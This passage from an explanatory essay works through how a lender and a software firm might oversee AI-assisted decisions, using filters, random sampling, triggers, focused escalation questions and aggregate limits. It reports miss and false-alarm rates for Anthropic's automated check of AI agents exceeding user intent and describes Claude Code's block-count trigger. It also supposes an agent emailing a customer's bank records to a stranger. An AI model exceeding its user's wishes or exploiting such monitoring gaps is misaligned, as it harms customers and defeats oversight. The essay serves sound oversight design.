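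Somebody has to decide what counts as unusual, and a filter that raises fewer false alarms usually misses more real problems. Anthropic tested an automated check with two stages. The quick first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which an AI agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Adding a slower second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, but the lender would face the same kind of choice. At 2,000 outputs a day, there would be about 170 false alarms with one stage and eight with both. The senior reviewer could easily deal with eight, but more of the real problems would never reach her.

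People also apply the filter to suit themselves. An officer who fears blame may escalate everything that could go wrong, while one whose manager complains about delays may escalate nothing.

With sampling after the fact, decisions go ahead and a reviewer checks some of them later. If the senior reviewer picks 20 of each day's 2,000 outputs at random, checking them takes her two hours. Her 20 escalated cases bring the total to four of her five hours. She can check the sample whenever no applicant is waiting for a decision.

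A sample of that size can easily miss rare errors. The income defect affects one application in a hundred, so a single day's sample has an 18% chance of including an affected application. The chance rises to 63% over five days and 98% over 20, but by day 20 the lender has wrongly declined about 400 people. If she had a reason to pick people with several jobs, taking half of each day's sample from that group would reveal about five mistakes a day. Sampling also finds errors too late to prevent harm that can't be undone.

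A trigger is a result, agreed in advance, that brings people back in. A halt is the most drastic response, but the lender can also set milder ones. For instance, if the senior reviewer finds three or more mistakes in a day's sample, officers might check every decline of that kind against the documents for a week. At the tool's overall error rate of 3%, a random sample would contain three or more mistakes about once every ten weeks, which seems a tolerable number of alarms.

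Claude Code has such a trigger. If the automated check blocks the agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again. But according to Anthropic's own evidence, manual approval is a weak safeguard. A user who has just seen three blocks in a row is presumably more alert than one who has clicked through 50 routine requests, though the published experiment did not test that.

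A trigger also needs people who have time to respond and know what to do. If it sends 180 extra cases to a reviewer who is already busy 95% of the time, most of them will wait in her queue. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), which reports the same poll more fully, found that 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding its AI systems.

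The lender can also shorten each review by escalating only the question that needs human judgement. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that a rule such as "complex cases go to a human" leaves complexity undefined and does not tell the person what to do. They suggest comparing a case where a rule worked with one where it failed to find the fact that made the difference. If a database holds that fact, the system can look it up. If establishing the fact takes judgement, the organisation gives that question to a named role.

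At the lender, the rule might be to count income from every job, and it might have failed for an applicant whose second job ended a week after she got the loan. The fact that matters is whether the second job will last. The senior reviewer would get the question "Is this second job likely to continue for a year?", with the contract and payslips, instead of a whole file marked "complex". If half of the reviewer's 20 daily cases could be reduced to a question that took two minutes, she would need 80 minutes a day instead of two hours.

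But a narrow question can hide the real problem. If the officer asks her only whether the second job will last, she may not notice that the tool never counted it. She should be able to open the whole file, and should sometimes do so even when the question looks simple. Li and Zhao also propose the method without having tried it in an organisation. They recognise that it depends on staff describing their failures honestly, which people are less willing to do if the record names them.

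Software developers already use AI to direct their attention in a similar way. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. It also reports that 25% used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention, and 13% to decide which pull requests did. Using AI this way saves time but increases the risk of automation bias.

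### Serious risks made of small decisions

However, delegation can let a large risk build up from decisions that are each too small for senior staff to see. Suppose the officers approve 600 loans of £5,000 to people who work at the same warehouse. Every applicant has a steady job and every loan is within the officer's limit. If the warehouse closes, the lender could lose much of the £3 million it lent to the workers there. Nobody decided to take that combined risk, and no executive would have approved it if asked.

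Something similar may be happening at the software company. Other researchers have linked AI-written code to growing complexity and to developers no longer understanding their own systems. He and colleagues warn that, with people examining less of the code, such problems "could accumulate unobserved". Although one unreviewed change hardly matters, several thousand could leave the company with software that nobody can safely repair.

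A senior person who approved every loan might not have seen the problem either. She would have reviewed the warehouse workers' applications one at a time, perhaps for 90 seconds each, with hundreds of others in between. Somebody has to look at totals to notice the risk, and a senior reviewer has time for that only if she is not approving every loan. An aggregate limit makes the check automatic. The lender could require her approval once its loans to any one employer's staff reach £1 million, so the officers would have to stop and ask her after the 200th loan.

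Such a limit works only if the lender records each applicant's employer and counts across all ten officers. Someone must also have anticipated the danger. Lenders know to worry about many borrowers depending on one employer, but no one at this lender had thought to count wrong declines among people with two jobs.

Audits can find risks that nobody listed. They work best if the auditors choose cases from every tier, including the lowest, and examine the combined effect of the decisions as well as whether each one followed the rules. He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to track the code that people no longer look at. The lender could do the same by listing the groups of applicants whose files nobody has properly checked since the last audit, and starting the next audit with them.

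The reply is fairly convincing for harm that builds up slowly and that the lender can repair. Even then, audits are infrequent, so the lender would also need the monthly error rates by group that its board should be getting. The reply is much less convincing where one small action can do lasting damage. If an AI agent emails a customer's bank records to a stranger, the email does not count against any lending limit, and an auditor who discovers it later cannot get the records back. The lender should require a person to approve any action of that kind beforehand, and keep requests few enough for that person to read each one.
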